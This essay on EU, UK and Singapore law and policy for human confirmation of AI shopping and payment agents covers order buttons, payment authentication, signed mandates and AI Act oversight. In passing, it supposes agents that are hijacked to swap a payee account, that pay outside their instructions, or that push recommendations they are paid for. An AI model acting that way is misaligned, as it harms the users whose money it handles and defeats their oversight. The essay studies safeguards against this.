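The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* probably doesn't help a customer who tells her own agent to buy one lamp if the agent types 11. The section refers to an error "made by the individual", and she made none. The contract and the ordinary law of mistake would decide the matter. Under English law, a contract binds the customer only if the agent had actual authority or appeared to have it, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The outcome could depend on what the shop had reason to believe about the agent's authority.

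### The European order button

The EU's stricter Consumer Rights Directive requires the seller to show the consumer the main details, including the total price, directly before an online order. The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay, usually by clicking a button with a label such as "order with obligation to pay". If the label isn't clear enough, the order doesn't bind the consumer. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that the button itself must make the obligation explicit (Baldari, 2024).

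A consumer can't waive these rights, but they don't apply to business purchases. The joinery workshop isn't covered when it orders timber, and neither is a sole trader buying for his business.

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) says it is unclear whether an agent can press the order button for a consumer. On one reading, the consumer acknowledges the payment through her agent, as she could through a friend who shops for her. On the other, the button exists to make a person notice the cost, so an agent's click would not count as her acknowledgment. The shop might then be unable to hold her to an order that looked like any other.

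Agents that order directly through a shop's programming interface never encounter a button. Busch suggests translating button requirements into the technical standards that agents and shops use to communicate. In the UK, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*, the retailer must provide a clear button, and this duty does not fall directly on the agent's provider. A provider could still commit an unfair practice if its design stopped retailers from complying.

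Until courts settle the question, developers can reduce the risk by involving the user. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, by Melcher, Culp and Harned, advises them to pause the agent so that the user can review a website's terms, or at least to record the terms and show them to the user afterwards. This is legal advice about keeping agents welcome on other companies' websites, so it doesn't establish that the law requires the pause.

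The right of withdrawal suits agents better because it applies even if nobody was watching the purchase. A consumer can usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, sellers have also had to provide an online withdrawal function, according to Bird & Bird's *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement and CJEU Referral on Order Button Compliance*.

However, the law gives no such right for many purchases that a seller can't easily resell, such as goods made to measure or a hotel room for a particular night. These include some of the purchases where confirmation matters most. If a customer's agent ordered the wrong size of staircase from the joinery workshop's website, she could not withdraw.

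### A proposed rule for shopping agents

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would fill part of this gap. Under Article 26, a company that offers consumers an agent that can make contracts would have to ask them, on first use, to choose among three settings. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers could choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet their own criteria, such as a price above €50, or none. They could change the setting at any time.

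The Commission has therefore rejected fixed approval as the general rule for shopping agents, with one exception. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting she chose.

The exception concerns the agent's loyalty to the consumer, not whether a purchase can be reversed. A consumer who has turned off all confirmations would still have to approve the purchase of a returnable €15 lamp if the shop had paid for the recommendation. But her agent could book a non-refundable €900 hotel room without asking, if nobody had paid it to suggest the hotel.

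It isn't clear how far the exception would reach. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report, relays the law firm Bristows' question of whether a commission paid only after a sale counts as payment for proposing the sale. William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant has an obvious interest in selling the shop's products, so it might never be able to buy them without asking.

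A confirmation is also a rather weak remedy for a conflict of interest. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that disclosure works only if consumers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. A consumer buying a lamp may see "This shop pays us" and still not know which cheaper lamp the agent left out. The paper would instead require providers to act in the user's best interests, especially in fields such as finance and health. A draft bill that US Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 takes a similar approach, but Congress has passed no general law on agents.

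The European proposal isn't law either. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Article 26 doesn't cover financial services, so a consumer's bank payments would depend on separate rules.

### Authenticating a payment

EU banks must use strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The customer proves who she is with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also tie the authentication to the exact amount and payee, and a change to either invalidates it.

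If the office manager authenticates a payment of €2,380 to the timber merchant and a hijacked agent then substitutes another account, the bank must not treat her authentication as covering the new payment. But if the invoice was fake from the start, she authenticates a payment to the thief, and the check proves only that she approved it.

A name check, which compares the payee's name with the account holder's, may help here. Euro-area banks have had to offer one for euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. If the agent fills in the payment, its software should pass any mismatch on to the office manager, who might otherwise never see it.

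The authentication requirement has helped reduce fraud, but criminals are adapting, according to a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority, a regulator (EBA (2025)). This is evidence that a compulsory confirmation can work across a whole market. However, authentication is good at stopping a thief who has stolen a customer's card details, which doesn't require the customer to notice anything. Its success against such thieves gives less reason to expect that she will spot a false invoice.

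Neither the customer nor the shop can waive the requirement. The European Banking Authority has even refused an exception for payments at shop terminals during cyberattacks, according to Vixio's *EBA Q&As Aim To Enhance Both Security And Usability In European Payments*. But the rules contain a list of exemptions that a bank may use, including these:

- **Small payments:** an online payment of up to €30, until the customer has made several in a row or spent a certain total without authenticating.
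- **Regular payments:** the same amount to the same payee, after the customer has authenticated the first one.
- **Trusted payees:** payments to anyone on a list that the customer keeps with the bank. Adding a payee requires authentication.
- **Low-risk payments:** online payments of up to €500, if the bank judges them low-risk and fraud is rare enough. For card payments, the permitted fraud rate is 0.13% of the value for payments up to €100, but only 0.01% for those up to €500.

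The list of trusted payees is a legally recognised standing permission. The office manager could add the timber merchant's account to it, and if the bank used the exemption, her agent could pay genuine invoices without her approval. Paying an invoice with a thief's account number would still require authentication. Confirmation is most useful when the account changes like this, though a user who expects the request may approve it without calling the merchant.

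The EU is close to replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. EU governments adopted their position on it in October 2026, and The Paypers reports that Parliament plans to vote on 14 December. If Parliament approves the regulation, most of its rules will apply from late 2028 or early 2029, and the name check will cover all transfers a few months later.

The new regulation would require a bank to refund a consumer tricked by someone posing as the bank, but it would not cover a thief posing as a timber merchant. Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but they generally don't have to refund those she did, so the office manager may lose her best claim to a refund if she approves the false invoice. It is unsettled whether a payment that an agent makes outside its instructions counts as unauthorised, and Busch lists this among the questions lawmakers need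 to answer.

### Mandates signed in advance

Several payment schemes for agents try to record what the user authorised. In the original design of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for the exact goods and price. A user who expects to be away signs an "intent mandate" with conditions, such as running shoes in size 42 for no more than €120, and the agent buys them when it finds a match. The signatures are cryptographic, so any later change to the conditions invalidates the signature.

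Visa and Mastercard introduced their own schemes the same year. These replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent, and let the cardholder set conditions for its use. If the agent tries to spend more than the cardholder allowed, the network or the bank can refuse the payment.

With a cart mandate the user approves one action, while an intent mandate gives the agent standing permission, although a narrow one can be almost as specific. If the mandate is "Pay €2,380 to this account on Friday", the agent has no more freedom than if the user clicked to approve the payment on Friday. With "Buy shoes for up to €120 from any shop", the agent can choose the shop, the price and the shoes.

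European payment law lets a customer consent to a series of payments in advance, so a bounded mandate can count as consent. But signing the mandate for shoes doesn't seem to satisfy strong customer authentication, which must be linked to an exact amount and payee, because the mandate names neither. One possible route is for the shop to collect the money, as with a subscription, so that the customer authenticates only the original mandate and not each payment. If the mandate didn't state the exact amount and the charge was higher than she could reasonably have expected, she can usually ask for a refund within eight weeks.

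The new rules on access to account data offer another model for payment mandates. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, companies that read customers' bank data will have to repeat authentication every 180 days, and customers will get a dashboard where they can withdraw access. A payment mandate with an expiry date and a similar dashboard would be easy to revoke, but 180 days would be far too long for a mandate to pay anyone any amount.

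### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the Act mostly identifies these by their intended use. An agent that ranks applicants for an apprenticeship at the workshop would normally be high-risk, because employment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that pays the timber merchant, deletes old drawings and posts opening hours would not be, even if its actions were irreversible.

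The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
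- stop the system safely.

The organisation using the system must assign this job to people with the necessary training and authority. These requirements were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

None of this requires a person to approve each irreversible action. At the workshop, the owner would have to be able to overrule the ranking of applicants, but Article 14 wouldn't require him to approve each rejection email. The EU's data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions about people, and may give a rejected applicant the right to have a person review the decision.

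Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains one true confirmation requirement. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions in policing and border control. The decision to require approval before an action only for this narrow, serious kind of mistake appears deliberate.

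### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, addresses irreversible actions more directly. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to define checkpoints where a person must approve actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments. It also advises them to make approval requests easy to understand and to check whether human oversight is working.

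Under the framework, organisations choose their own checkpoints, and there is no penalty for having none. That makes it much weaker than a law, but an organisation that found its staff approving everything could replace the approval prompt with a better control without breaking any rule.

Banks in Europe have received similar advice from their own industry. A June report from the Euro Banking Association (2026), which is not the regulator with the same initials, recommended human checkpoints for "critical decisions" and clear limits on what an agent may decide. It also recommended allocating liability clearly, which an approval step doesn't do by itself.

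### Whether regulators should require fixed approvals

A legal requirement would protect people who don't know which agents are safe. A novice who chooses the cheapest agent would get the same confirmation prompt as a well-informed user. The requirement would also help careful providers, which might otherwise lose customers to rivals that never ask for confirmation.

The same prompt doesn't suit everyone. Busch suggests a "circuit-breaker" that requires a person to confirm again above a certain value, or for certain kinds of product. By the earlier arithmetic, the value limit should be about €556 for a careful reader and about €3,700 for a careless one. If the law set it at €500, the careless reader would lose a little on every request between €500 and €3,700.

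The effect on competition is also mixed. Busch warns that a uniform rule could be too lenient towards agents built into a phone's operating system, which may control most of what a user sees, and needlessly strict towards independent ones. The Commission's conflict rule does distinguish between business models. William Fry expects it to favour agents funded by subscriptions, which could act without asking the user in cases where agents funded by commissions would have to ask.

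The disadvantage may be modest. Suppose a free agent earns commission on 60 purchases a year, and each confirmation takes the user a minute. The confirmations would take an hour a year, worth €30 if the user's time is valued at €30 an hour. A subscription of €5 a month costs €60 a year. Many users would still choose the free agent, especially if they didn't count their time.

A mandate would burden small developers more than large ones. If building and documenting the required controls costs €20,000, a developer with 1,000 users pays €20 per user, while a company with ten million pays a fifth of a cent. A standard component that anyone could reuse would reduce the difference. Open-source agents pose another difficulty, because a user who runs one on his own computer can delete the check.

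The most serious objection to such a law is that it could preserve a prompt that doesn't work. European websites have asked visitors for permission to use cookies for more than a decade, and many people click whatever makes the banner disappear. If a law required approval before every permanent deletion, a developer who built a reliable bin that keeps deleted items for 90 days might still have to keep a prompt that most users ignored. Repealing the requirement would take years, and few politicians would want to be responsible for removing a safeguard.

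Letting users choose has critics too. When the Commission proposed letting people switch off addictive features in apps, Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objected that a hidden "off" switch puts "all the responsibility on the user", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The objection has some force for agents, since a hurried user may pick "confirm none" on the first day. But Article 26 would at least make the user choose openly before the agent buys anything, and lawmakers could add a waiting period.

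A duty to get approval for every irreversible action would be very hard to enforce. Reviewers can't agree which actions are irreversible, and a court would have to decide whether a deleted post or a cancelled booking counted. A narrower duty would be easier to apply and defend. For example, regulators could require confirmation when an agent pays more than a set amount to an account it hasn't paid before, or when somebody tries to expand the agent's permissions.

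Regulators could suspend a confirmation requirement when it is no longer useful, using the low-risk exemption in European payment law as a model. Under that exemption, a bank can skip authentication for some payments only while its measured fraud rate stays below a limit. Regulators could similarly let a provider stop asking users to confirm payments of up to €100 while its agents' rate of mistaken payments stayed low, and require the prompts again if the rate rose.

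Mistaken payments are harder to count than fraud, because a user may never notice that the agent ordered the wrong item. A provider would also have an incentive to undercount them, so an outside auditor would have to check a sample of payments against what users had asked for.
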